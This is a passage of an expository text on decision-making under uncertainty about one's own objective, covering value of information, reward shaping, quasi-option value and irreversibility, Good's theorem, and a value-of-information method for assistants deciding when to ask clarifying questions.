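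Calculating the value of information in a realistic model requires a computer. The direct method is nested simulation. The analyst draws a value for the unknown of interest, simulates everything else many times to find the best choice given that value, and then repeats the process with another value. *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2017) compares quicker methods that reuse a single ordinary simulation. Each run of that simulation draws values for all the unknowns together and records how every option performs.

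One such method sorts the runs by the unknown of interest, cuts the list into blocks and finds the best option in each block. The estimate depends heavily on the number of blocks. It is close to zero with very few blocks and approaches the full EVPI with very many, because each block then contains so few runs that the method in effect picks the best option with every unknown revealed.

Heath and colleagues recommend regression instead. For each option, the analyst fits a smooth curve that predicts the payoff from the unknown of interest. She then takes the highest curve's value in each simulation run, averages those values, and subtracts the average for the option that is best overall. The University of Sheffield's *SAVI* (2025), a free web tool, computes partial EVPI in seconds from an existing simulation. To use such methods for an uncertain objective, she would draw a candidate objective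 in each run, with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and score every option on the common scale.

### Why not knowing is often harmless

EVPI is zero when one option is best under every candidate objective. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano say that there is then no decision problem at all. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress* describes a case close to this. The app cut health care costs by an estimated SEK 46,359 per person and improved health by 0.0065 quality-adjusted life years, so a health service going by these averages should offer it however it weighs health against money.

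The health estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.0219 to 0.0349, so the app might do some harm. But at SEK 500,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a loss of 0.0219 is worth about SEK 11,000, far less than the estimated saving. The total EVPI was about SEK 5.4 million, almost all of it due to uncertainty about costs, while knowing the health effect exactly was worth SEK 12.

Even when the best option varies between objectives, the agent may lose little by choosing an option that is slightly wrong. The decision analysts Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards studied such *flat maxima*, where payoffs barely fall as the agent moves away from the best choice. Suppose someone has 100 free hours to divide between music and gardening, and each is worth the square root of the hours she spends on it, times a weight. She is unsure whether the weights are 0.6 for music and 0.4 for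 gardening or the other way round. If she thinks the two equally likely, she should split her time evenly, which scores 7.07. If she knew the weights, she would spend 69 hours on the pursuit she cared about more, but her score would rise by only 2%, to 7.21.

Knowing the true weights helps more when the possible weights are further apart, because the curve isn't flat everywhere. If they were 0.9 and 0.1, the even split would still score 7.07, but knowing which pursuit she preferred would raise her score to 9.06. Straub and colleagues show that when the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal choice, EVPI is proportional to the variance of that ideal. Halving the spread of the candidates therefore cuts EVPI to a quarter.

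A flat maximum is easy to confuse with a tie between averages. If the landowner gave each objective a credence of one half, building and leaving the valley wild would both average 0, but the choice would still matter. Her EVPI would rise to 0.5 × 10 = 5, because a different choice is much better under each objective.

Some differences between candidate objectives never affect which policy is best. For example, if the candidates are all the same reward function multiplied by different positive numbers, they favour the same policy, so knowing which one is the true objective would not improve the choice of policy.

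In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified another harmless change, *potential-based shaping*. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy starting from the same state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

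Suppose the cleaning robot has γ = 0.5, the kitchen has a potential of 0 and the hall has a potential of 4. Moving from the kitchen to the hall then earns an extra 2, moving back subtracts 4, and staying in the hall subtracts 2 a step. If the robot starts in the kitchen, its discounted extra rewards add up to zero whether it alternates between the rooms, settles in the hall or never leaves the kitchen. With a plain bonus of 2 for each entry to the hall, the robot could instead collect the bonus repeatedly by going in and out.

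Shaping adds the same constant to a candidate's score for every policy. Unlike multiplication, it therefore leaves the EVPI and the ranking of policies by average score unchanged, even when it affects only one of several conflicting candidates.

An agent may therefore need to know only a little about its reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, tested this with a program that starts with only an upper and lower limit for each reward. The program finds the policy with the smallest maximum *regret*, which is a policy's loss compared with the best one. It then asks the user whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its range. It chooses rewards that have wide ranges and come up often under either its current policy or the rival policy that could beat it by the most.

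In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the program needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy and prove it optimal. By then, the ranges of possible reward values still had 67.8% of their original total width. A simpler strategy, always halving the widest range, narrowed the total much further, to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly.

Regan and Boutilier also tested the program on a 900-reward problem about sharing computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the program asked about only 12% of the rewards. The program doesn't average its candidates, but the results also apply to an agent that does, because once the largest possible regret is zero, the policy is best for every remaining reward function and therefore for their average. However, the problems were small, and the simulated users always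 answered correctly, which real people may not.

### Information that the agent cannot get

A high expected value of perfect information (EVPI) means that knowing the true objective would be valuable, but not that the agent should choose differently if it can't get that information. The traveller who might want to hike or swim expects 6 from the lake and would get 10 if she knew which holiday she wanted, so her EVPI is 4. If the mountains and the coast were each worth 20 when they suited her and −10 when they didn't, instead of 10 and 0, her EVPI would rise to 14. In both cases, she should choose the lake if she has to book before finding out which holiday she wants.

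In Straub and colleagues' example, the most valuable unknown is the heaviest load the system will ever face. Knowing it would be worth 1.88 million euros, but no research can reveal it in advance. The total expected value of perfect information (EVPI) includes this load and comes to 2.3 million euros. Straub and colleagues consider that figure misleading and prefer to report 0.92 million, the value of knowing everything that research could in principle discover.

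Real research also leaves some doubt. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes EVPI from the *expected value of sample information*, the value of a particular set of data. Straub and colleagues calculate this for records of past loads. As the number of records grows, the value rises towards a limit of 336,000 euros, the value of knowing exactly how heavy the loads tend to be. The statistician I. J. Good showed that free information can't lower the expected payoff of an agent that averages. But studies cost money, so *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (2016) treats an EVPI above the cost of research as a necessary but not sufficient condition for doing the research.

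The value of learning the true objective also depends on when the landowner learns it. If she learns it only after the first period, and can clear her buildings at no cost, the information is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to her, half of what it would be worth today. If the buildings are permanent, building now makes the later information worthless, which gives her a reason to wait that economists call quasi-option value.

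## When should an irreversible action be put off?

If the landowner will learn her true objective before the second period whatever she does, and can clear her buildings at no cost, she should build at once. Building now is worth 4 in total and waiting is worth 3, because she can act on what she learns equally well either way.

If the buildings are permanent, the news can't help her once she has built. Building now is then worth 1 in each period, or 2 in total. Waiting is still worth 3, because she will build in the second period only if she has learned that income matters. So she should wait, even though building has the higher average value in each period.

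| After the first period | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns her objective and can clear the buildings | 4 | 3 | Build |
| She learns her objective but the buildings are permanent | 2 | 3 | Wait |
| She learns nothing but can clear the buildings | 2 | 1 | Build |
| She learns nothing and the buildings are permanent | 2 | 1 | Build |

If the landowner learns nothing by waiting, waiting is worth only 1, because she will build in the second period anyway. Someone certain that building was worth 1 a period would build at once in all four cases. The landowner's uncertainty affects her decision only when she will learn more later and building now would stop her from using what she learns.

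### Quasi-option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed this kind of choice for the development of wild land, as did Claude Henry in work published the same year. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) set out the model in notation that Hanemann had introduced.

Let d₁ be the share of the land that the owner develops in the first period and d₂ the further share she develops in the second. Neither can be negative, so she can add development but never remove it. The first-period benefit is B₁(d₁), and the second-period benefit is B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), where θ is her true objective, which she doesn't yet know. Economists usually take θ to be a fact instead, such as whether a wild plant will prove useful in medicine.

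The model also assumes that she maximises her expected total and that her first choice has no effect on what she learns about θ. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so she always does best by developing either all of the land or none of it. Write V* for the value of a first choice if no news will come, and V̂ for its value if she will learn θ before the second period:

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

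V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

V*(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

In the first line she picks one option for the second period and gets its average result. In the second line she picks the best option for each possible θ, and the formula averages those best results. The average of the best results is never lower than the best of the averages, so V̂(0) is at least as high as V*(0). The third line is the same with or without news, because nothing is left to decide once the valley is fully developed. News can therefore strengthen the case for waiting but never the case for building. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*.

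The *quasi-option value* is V̂(0) − V*(0), the amount that news adds to the value of waiting. For the landowner it is 3 − 1 = 2. If she had already decided to leave the valley wild for the first period, learning her objective before the second would be worth 2 points to her. This equals the 0.4 chance that the news stops her from building, times the 5 points she gains in that case by not building.

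If she ignored the news, building would seem better than waiting by 2 − 1 = 1. The quasi-option value is 2, which is larger than this lead, so she should wait. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a tax that corrects the choice of a planner who forgets that news is coming. The tax reduces the value of building from 2 to 0, below the 1 that such a planner would assign to waiting. A planner who has already allowed for the news shouldn't add the tax, because that would count the same benefit twice.

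Even a permanent building can be worth starting today. If the landowner's credence that income matters were 0.8, building would average 3 a period, or 6 in total, while waiting for the news would be worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. The quasi-option value would be 1, less than building's apparent lead of 3. The prospect of news changes her first choice only when her credence is between a half and two thirds. Below that range she should wait, and above it she should build, whether or not news is coming.

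Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper estimates the effect in a partly hypothetical case. Breeders might use a wild perennial relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, to produce a perennial crop, but only if its habitat survives. If preservation has a 25% chance of yielding any such benefit, its expected future benefit is $0.763 billion, compared with $3.111 billion for developing the land. The quasi-option value is $0.328 billion. Immediate development is right only if its current-period benefit exceeds that of preservation by more than this amount, whereas a planner who ignored future research would develop if the benefit were greater by any amount.

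### How it differs from the value of information

The landowner's quasi-option value is 2, but the news is worth only 1 to her overall. Her best plan is worth 3 if news is coming and 2 if it isn't, in which case she would build at once. The quasi-option value is larger because it compares waiting with news to waiting without it, and without news she wouldn't wait.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, concludes that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole problem but never less than it. If the agent would wait with news coming, the news is worth V̂(0) minus the higher of V*(0) and V*(1), which can't exceed the quasi-option value, V̂(0) − V*(0). If the agent would build even with news coming, the news is worth nothing, but the quasi-option value can still be positive, as happens when the landowner's credence in income is 0.8.

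Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised another measure in their 1994 book on investment. They compare a firm's chance to invest with a *call option*, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. Economists call such investment opportunities *real options*. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better the firm does if it can wait and learn than if it must invest now or never. The landowner would get 2 if she had to build now or never and expects 3 if she can wait, so her option value in their sense is 1.

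In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher argued that this measure and quasi-option value are the same. His derivation works if the agent would wait whether or not news was coming, but the landowner would build at once if no news were coming. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two are equal only in special cases, and that Fisher conceded the point.

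That paper illustrates the difference with Dixit and Pindyck's example. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period forever. A widget sells for 200 now, and from the next period on it will sell for 100 or 300, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, investing now is worth 600, committing now to invest next period is worth 545, and waiting to see the price is worth 773. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of waiting minus the value of investing now, which is 173. The quasi-option value instead subtracts the value of committing now to invest next period, which gives about 227.

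Dixit and Pindyck's value can be higher than the quasi-option value, but only because it includes something besides information. The 2015 paper also says that this difference shows Hanemann was wrong about the minimum. Suppose materials are scarce this year, so the landowner would lose 4 points under either objective by building permanently in the first period, while her second-period payoffs stay the same. If she had to choose now or never, she would not build and would get 0. If she can wait, she expects 3 with news and 1 without. Dixit and Pindyck's value is then 3 and the quasi-option value is 2. The extra point comes from being able to build next year even if she learns nothing. The news itself is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so Hanemann's minimum still holds.

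### News that the agent cannot influence

These results help settle the dispute between Cyert and DeGroot and their critic Houlding over whether news that an agent can't influence should change its choice today. Houlding argued that it shouldn't, because the agent can't expect the news to change its beliefs on average.

The landowner with permanent buildings is a counterexample. She will receive the same news whether she builds or waits, yet she should wait if the news is coming and build if it isn't. Her valuation of building will still average 1, as it does now, but waiting lets her build only if she learns that income matters, which makes the second period worth 3 to her.

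Houlding's own method for a series of decisions lets the options at each step depend on the agent's earlier actions, so applying it to permanent buildings would also lead the landowner to wait. His general statement omits the condition that today's act must not limit later ones.

Cyert and DeGroot also claimed too much. The news makes no difference to the landowner's first choice if she can clear her buildings at no cost, or if the buildings are permanent and her credence that income matters is 0.8. News that the agent can't influence *may* change the first choice, provided that that choice affects how much the agent can gain from the news.

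### When waiting also closes off options

An act can be irreversible in practice even if undoing it is physically possible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give the example of a lakeside steel mill that someone could later convert into a bowling alley. Today's decision depends on whether anyone expects that the conversion could ever be profitable.

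Suppose the landowner can pay to clear her buildings. If clearing costs 5 or more, she gains nothing by it, so the buildings might as well be permanent. If it costs 4, building now is worth 1 + 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 she expects from waiting. She should build now only if clearing costs less than 2.5.

An act can be irreversible for one agent and not for another with different candidate objectives. Fisher and Hanemann point out that a decision to pollute a lake might wipe out its trout and still not be irreversible in their sense, if the trout matter little enough compared with the planner's other aims. An agent unsure of its objective has to consider whether it might want to reverse its decision under any of the objectives it considers possible.

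Doing nothing can also close off options. In the same paper, an authority must decide whether to make a town treat its sewage. Nutrients from the sewage feed algae, which sink, decay and release the nutrients again, so a lake may stay in poor condition long after the sewage stops. Meanwhile, another species may permanently replace the lake's trout. The authority can let the pollution resume if it acts now and later generations turn out to care little about the lake, but it may have no remedy if it delays and they turn out to care a great deal.

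The landowner could be in a similar position. Suppose her planning permission lapses after this period, she can clear buildings at no cost, and her credence that income matters is only 0.45. Building then has an expected value of −0.5 a period, so she would leave the valley wild if she expected to learn nothing. But if she will learn before the second period whether income matters, she should build. She expects to lose 0.5 in the first period, but in the second she will keep the buildings only if income matters, which is worth 0.45 × 5 = 2.25. Building is therefore worth 1.75 in total, compared with 0 for waiting.

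One might object that every act is irreversible. A landowner who waits can never recover the first period's income, and nobody can return to the moment before a choice. If so, advice to avoid irreversible actions is useless, because it rules out waiting too. But the argument for waiting needs only a comparison of how much the news would help after each act:

[V̂(0) − V*(0)] − [V̂(1) − V*(1)]

Fisher and Hanemann use a difference of this kind as the general form of quasi-option value. If it is positive, the prospect of news is a reason to wait, and if it is negative, a reason to build. The first-period payoffs already include the income lost by waiting, so it needs no separate treatment. With permanent buildings, the difference is (3 − 1) − (2 − 2) = 2. If the landowner can clear them at no cost, it is (3 − 1) − (4 − 2) = 0, which is why the news doesn't affect her choice.

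Sometimes both acts are costly to reverse, which economists call *competing irreversibilities*. If clearing the buildings costs 4, the landowner should wait, as before. But if waiting also adds 3 to the cost of building later, it is worth only 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 1.2, compared with 2.4 for building now, so she should build now. If both choices were completely final, the news would be worthless and she should act on her average objective.

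In climate policy, acting early and waiting can both be hard to undo, a conflict that Charles Kolstad studied in 1996. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which favours cutting emissions early, but a country that spends heavily on equipment to cut them can't get the money back if the danger turns out to be small. The fact that emissions are irreversible therefore doesn't establish whether the prospect of better information favours cutting early or waiting.

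Timing can make the answer unclear even without such a conflict. Fisher and Hanemann show that the prospect of news always strengthens the case for action in what they call a *critical period*, when an authority expects that if it doesn't act now, acting later could never be worthwhile. If the damage becomes permanent only after a second period of pollution, the authority could pollute now, learn something and still act in time. News is then useful after either choice, and might be more useful after polluting. They suspect that acting early usually preserves more of the value of news, but they leave this to case studies.

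The landowner also receives her news without doing anything to get it. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper contrasts this with an oil company that can find out what lies under the seabed only by drilling. If the landowner could learn how much she minds buildings only by putting some up, the prospect of learning would be a reason to build at least a few.

### Choosing how much to do

The landowner chooses between building and not building. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions change when an agent can choose any level of development in between. Expecting new information can then lead an agent to do *more* of something it can't undo.

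Suppose someone has 100 units of money to spend over two years. She knows what she wants this year, and any money she spends on it is spent irreversibly. Next year either travel or music will matter to her, with equal odds, and anything she spends on the other will be wasted. If she learns which one matters before she has to book, she can spend all her remaining money on it. If she doesn't, her best plan is to split that money evenly between the two and waste half.

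How much she should spend this year depends on how her score for a year rises with c, the amount she spends usefully in it:

| Score for the year | Spends this year if no news is coming | Spends this year if news is coming |
|---|---|---|
| √c | 67 | 50 |
| log c | 50 | 50 |
| −1/c | 41 | 50 |

News doubles the useful spending she gets from each unit she saves. That gives her a reason to save more, because saving is more rewarding, and a reason to save less, because she needs less money to have a good second year. The first reason is stronger with the √c score, but the second is stronger with the −1/c score, which falls steeply when she has little to spend. With the −1/c score, the prospect of news therefore makes her spend more now.

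*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution* is low. This elasticity measures how willing someone is to accept less in one period in return for more in another. It is 2 for the √c score, 1 for log c and 0.5 for −1/c.

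Epstein (1980) gave a general test in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Let a be the amount the agent does now, and let j(a, p) be the best expected total it can achieve if it has credences p when it makes its next choice. The derivative of j with respect to a is the rate at which j changes as the agent does more now. If this derivative is convex in p, news that could move the credences up or down raises its average, so the agent should do more now, whereas if it is concave, the agent should do less.

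The test is hard to apply because j already contains the solution to the agent's later problem. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) instead looked for conditions on the agent's payoffs. They found that for most payoff functions the answer depends on the agent's credences and on the kind of news it expects, so no general rule exists. They identified the exceptions, which include every case where payoffs are linear in the unknown quantity. They also list earlier studies that applied Epstein's test, including Kolstad's and a 2000 study of climate policy by Gollier, Jullien and Treich.

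The classic result still holds in one important case where the choice is one of degree. If the agent can raise an investment later but never lower it, and its total payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on the first level and another that depends only on the second, then the prospect of better information always favours a smaller investment today. The spending example is different because every unit she spends this year reduces what she can achieve next year, however she divides the rest.

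The result also depends on treating irreversibility as an absolute barrier. Salanié and Treich replaced the barrier with an adjustment cost that rises smoothly as the agent moves away from its initial choice. The effect of news then depended on fine details of how the cost rises. In one of their examples, an investor pays a cost that depends only on the size of the change in her holdings, not on where she starts, so news about returns doesn't affect her initial choice.

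Their explanation for all these cases is that better news favours first choices that make later mistakes more harmful, because an agent that expects to be well informed is less likely to make them. If the landowner waits, a wrong decision in the second period lowers her payoff by 5, but if she has already built permanently, she has no decision left to get wrong. With the −1/c score, dividing the money badly does more harm when little is left, so the prospect of news favours spending more this year. On this explanation, an agent should sometimes choose the act that leaves it less room for easy adjustment later.

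### Preserving resources for people who may want something else

Some economists have applied this reasoning to planners who don't know what later generations will value. In their models the objective changes as new people replace the old, whereas the landowner's stays fixed while she learns about it. The planners want to satisfy later preferences as well as present ones, so they face much the same calculation.

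Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, ask whether this uncertainty should make a society conserve more. Their planner has a fixed stock of a resource such as oil, and people benefit only from consuming it. At some unknown date, the benefit from any amount of consumption will be multiplied either by 1 + α, with probability q, or by 1 − β, with probability 1 − q. The change happens only once. The average multiplier is

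Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

If Γ = 1, the planner should consume the resource as if preferences would never change. For example, an even chance that people will value oil 50% more or 50% less gives no reason to save extra. If Γ is above 1 and the date of the change is known, the planner should consume less at the start, and if Γ is below 1 it should consume more.

In a simplified version with two periods, suppose the planner has 100 units to consume. The benefit in each period is the square root of consumption, and the second period's benefit will be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal odds. The average multiplier is 1, so the planner should leave 50 units for the second period. If the possible multipliers were 2 and 0.5, their average would be 1.25 and the planner should leave about 61 units.

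Beltratti and colleagues explain the result by saying that their planner is neutral towards risk about preferences. Another explanation is that the news wouldn't change what the planner does. It only multiplies the benefit of all later consumption by the same positive number, which doesn't change the best way to use what remains. The planner can therefore work with the average from the start.

Their broader conclusion, that a positive option value requires believing later generations will value the environment more *on average*, doesn't hold in general. The landowner's news leaves the average value of building at 1, yet her quasi-option value is 2, because she will act differently depending on what she learns.

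Beltratti and colleagues' second model is closer to the landowner's case. In this model, people also benefit from the stock that remains, as they might from a standing forest, and only how much they value that stock may change. The planner uses up some of the resource and then stops. Uncertainty can make the planner preserve more or less than it would if preferences were certain to stay the same. It preserves less when people are sufficiently unlikely to come to value the stock more.

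They found balanced uncertainty hard to analyse in this second model, but their equations imply that if the multipliers on the value of the stock average 1, the planner should preserve more than a planner certain of unchanged preferences would. If people come to value the stock more, they keep the extra unit and benefit in full from the increase, but if they come to value it less, they can limit the loss by consuming it. The extra unit is therefore worth more on average than if preferences were certain to stay the same.

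Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, objected that these models treat consumption and the environment as separate sources of benefit. In their own model, people's benefit depends on the two together:

U(C, Q) = (C × Q^φ)^(1 − 1/σ) / (1 − 1/σ)

C is consumption, Q is environmental quality, and φ is how much people care about the environment relative to consumption. σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, assumed to be below 1. Consumption reduces environmental quality, which regenerates at a constant rate. At some date, φ will either rise or fall. A society counts as more conservative if it consumes less relative to its environmental quality than it would if φ were certain not to change.

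When the date of the change is known, the answer depends on the state of the environment the society can otherwise expect at that date:

- **Poor:** the society should be more conservative if φ is sufficiently likely to rise. Low initial quality, slow regeneration, impatience and a change that is coming soon all make this case more likely.
- **Intermediate:** it should never be more conservative, however likely φ is to rise.
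- **Good:** it should be more conservative only if φ is sufficiently likely to *fall*.

This last result follows from the form of U, though it seems backwards. When environmental quality is high, people who care more about it already benefit more from it than people who have stopped caring, so leaving them an extra unit helps them less.

Even a society that should be more conservative may not need to change much immediately. If the change in preferences is far off, the best plan departs noticeably from the one for unchanged preferences only as the date approaches. When the date is unknown, a society with a good environment and strong growth prospects may do best by consuming heavily at first, as insurance against being worse off later. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert think people will probably care more about the environment in future, but conclude that this alone doesn't justify a marked change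 in behaviour now.

If σ equals 1, the formula reduces to log C + φ log Q, so consumption and the environment again contribute separately. The planner should then be more conservative exactly when it expects φ to rise on average, as in the simpler models.

The more surprising results also depend on how the model compares one generation's benefit with another's. Measuring environmental quality in smaller units makes every value of Q larger. When σ is below 1, this multiplies the utility functions for high and low φ by different amounts, much as Houlding's rescaling multiplied only one of the two candidate objectives. A society could therefore move from the "poor" case to the "good" one without any change in its environment. When σ equals 1, changing the units only adds a constant to each function, so the planner's decision stays the same.

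## When is it worth trying, asking or reflecting to find out what one wants?

So far, the landowner's news has arrived whatever she did. More often, an agent has to do something to find out what it wants, such as taste an unfamiliar fruit, ask a question or think harder. Each of these takes time, if nothing else, so it is worth doing only if the agent expects to gain more from what it learns than it gives up to learn it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the expected gain, before subtracting what the agent gives up, is never negative for an agent that averages.

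### Good's theorem

Let E stand for something the agent might learn and p(E) for its probability. If the agent chooses now, it expects max_A EU(A), the expected utility of the act that currently looks best. If it learns E first, it expects max_A EU(A | E). The theorem says that

Σ_E p(E) × max_A EU(A | E) ≥ max_A EU(A)

For the proof, let A* be the act that looks best now. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose A*, so the best act given E is at least as good as A* given E:

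max_A EU(A | E) ≥ EU(A* | E)

If we multiply both sides by p(E) and sum over everything the agent might learn, the right-hand side becomes EU(A*), which gives the theorem. The gain is positive only if some possible news would make another act better than A*. The proof holds whether the news concerns facts or the agent's objective.

Suppose the landowner must decide today whether to build in both periods, which has an expected value of 2. A friend who knows her well is equally likely to tell her that she cares more about income or that she cares more about the valley. The friend is sometimes wrong, so hearing "income" would raise her credence in income only from 0.6 to 0.75, and hearing "the valley" would lower it only to 0.45. She would build only after hearing "income", so the expected value of deciding after she hears the friend's opinion is 0.5 × (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10) = 2.5. The opinion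 is therefore worth 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 to her.

### When free information can hurt

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out several assumptions behind the theorem and argues that real agents may violate them.

**The agent averages.** In the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, an agent can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. One version starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement times the *square* of the probability of getting at least that much. Building is then worth −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8 to the landowner, so she would leave the valley wild and get 0. If her friend said "income", building would be worth −10 + 0.75² × 20 = 1.25, so she would build. But before she hears the friend's opinion, listening gives her a 12.5% chance of −10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 37.5% chance of 10. She values this at −10 +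 0.875² × 10 + 0.375² × 10, or about −0.94, so she would rather not listen, because the friend might mislead her into building.

Asking can leave an agent worse off if the answer would make her credences inexact. Suppose another acquaintance either always tells the truth or always lies, and the landowner has no idea how likely each is. Whether he says "income" or "the valley", her credence in income could then reasonably be anything from 0 to 1. If she judges each act by the least favourable credence in that range, she will refuse to build after either answer. Without asking, her credence is exactly 0.6 and building is worth 2, so she would do better not to ask.

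**The agent is sure that it will respond correctly.** Neth points out that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should allow for mistakes. Small doubts about its response matter only when the information is worth little. Suppose the landowner sees a 5% chance that she will panic and leave the valley wild, whatever her friend says. Listening is then worth 0.95 × 2.5 = 2.375, which is still more than the 2 she expects without listening. But if the friend's opinion were so vague that it raised her expected total only to 2.05, the same doubt would reduce this to about 1.95, and she should not listen.

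**The theorem assumes that learning changes nothing else.** London and Mohseni cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that other people's reactions can make information harmful. A neighbour might offer the landowner something worth 3 points to her, under either objective, if she promises not to build. If he sees her consulting her friend, he might withdraw the offer in the hope that she will decide not to build anyway. Consulting her friend would then leave her 0.5 points worse off. The theorem also doesn't cover experiences that change what the agent wants, or cases where the agent hands the decision to someone else instead of hearing that person's view and then choosing.

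### Trying

A shopper who is unsure whether she likes bananas can find out by eating one, but this uses up a lunch. In Houlding's version of the example, an apple is worth 1 to her and a banana is worth either 0 or 2. Let p be her credence that the banana is worth 0. For a single lunch, she should choose the banana only if its expected value, 2(1 − p), is above 1, which means p is below one half.

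If she has n lunches to buy, eating only apples gives her n. Suppose she starts with a banana and one taste tells her everything. With probability p, she gets nothing that day and eats apples for the other n − 1 days. With probability 1 − p, she eats bananas every day and gets 2n. Her expected total is

p(n − 1) + (1 − p) × 2n = 2n − p(n + 1)

This is greater than n whenever p < n/(n + 1). So with three lunches ahead of her, she should try the banana if the chance that she will dislike it is below 75%, and with nine, if it is below 90%.

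If she dislikes the banana, she loses 1 point once, but if she likes it, she gains 1 point at every lunch she has left. With n lunches left and a probability p that she dislikes it, trying the banana gains her an average of (1 − p) × n − p points compared with eating only apples. This gain is largest on the first day, so if the banana is worth trying at all, she should try it then. Houlding shows more generally that a given piece of information can only lose value by arriving later in a series of decisions.

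These later lunches affect her decision only because she can switch back. If she had to choose one fruit for all n days, she would compare n with 2(1 − p)n, and the threshold would be one half for any n.

One taste may mislead the shopper, for instance if the banana is unripe. In another of Houlding's examples, a banana is worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, for an average of 0.9, and each taste gives the right impression only 70% of the time. If the shopper has two lunches to buy, she expects 1.95 if she starts with a banana and 2 if she buys only apples, so she shouldn't try the banana. With three lunches, she expects 3.02 if she starts with a banana and 3 from apples, so trying it is barely worthwhile. If tasting were perfectly reliable, two lunches would be enough, because starting with a banana would be worth 2.1. Less reliable trials therefore need more later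 choices to be worthwhile.

Houlding also introduces *trial aversion*, a reluctance to try things whose value depends on unknown tastes. In his example, the banana is equally likely to suit the shopper badly, moderately or well. If she is trial-averse, these outcomes are worth about 0.31, 1 and 1.41 to her, and an apple is worth 1. The banana averages 0.90, so she takes the apple. If she had two lunches to buy, starting with the banana would be worth about 2.04, compared with 2 for two apples, so she should try it. For an agent that averages over its possible tastes, trial aversion lowers the value of the first try but isn't a separate reason to avoid learning.

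There is some evidence that people think ahead in this way. Houlding describes a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of about 3,000 American households buying laundry detergent. A model in which shoppers considered what each purchase would teach them fit the data slightly better than one in which they bought whatever currently seemed best. The small difference suggests that either model would explain most purchases.

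### Asking

An assistant can ask its user what she wants, but every question takes up her time. Many systems keep asking until they are sure enough of what the user wants. This can waste questions, because an assistant may be very uncertain about something that hardly affects what it should do. Suppose a user asks who won the World Cup in 2019. She could mean women's football, cricket or rugby, but a reply naming all three winners would serve her almost as well as the exact answer, so there is little point in asking.

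Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that estimates whether a question is worth its cost. They treat the conversation as an assistance game. At each turn, REVOIR uses a language model to carry out these steps:

1. It lists possible intents, five in the main experiment, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
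2. It drafts an answer, scores the answer against each intent and takes the weighted average. This is the value of acting now.
3. It proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the user's reply under every possible intent, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average score, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply, is the value of asking.
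4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise acts.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of her correction to the value of acting, so acting, like asking, can be a way to find out what she wants.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of Good's theorem for an assistant that chooses from the same set of answers before and after a question. REVOIR instead drafts a new answer after each reply, and only one in the main experiment, so it might not find the best answer available. They show that asking is still worthwhile if the new drafts are close enough to the best and the information is valuable enough.

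They tested the method on *CondAmbigQA*, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and graded each final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the assistant's first answer ends the conversation.

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 |
| REVOIR, low word budget | 1.9 | 0.54 |
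| REVOIR, high word budget | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| Same method, but seeking to reduce uncertainty, high word budget | 9.1 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary prompting to reason and then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.54 |
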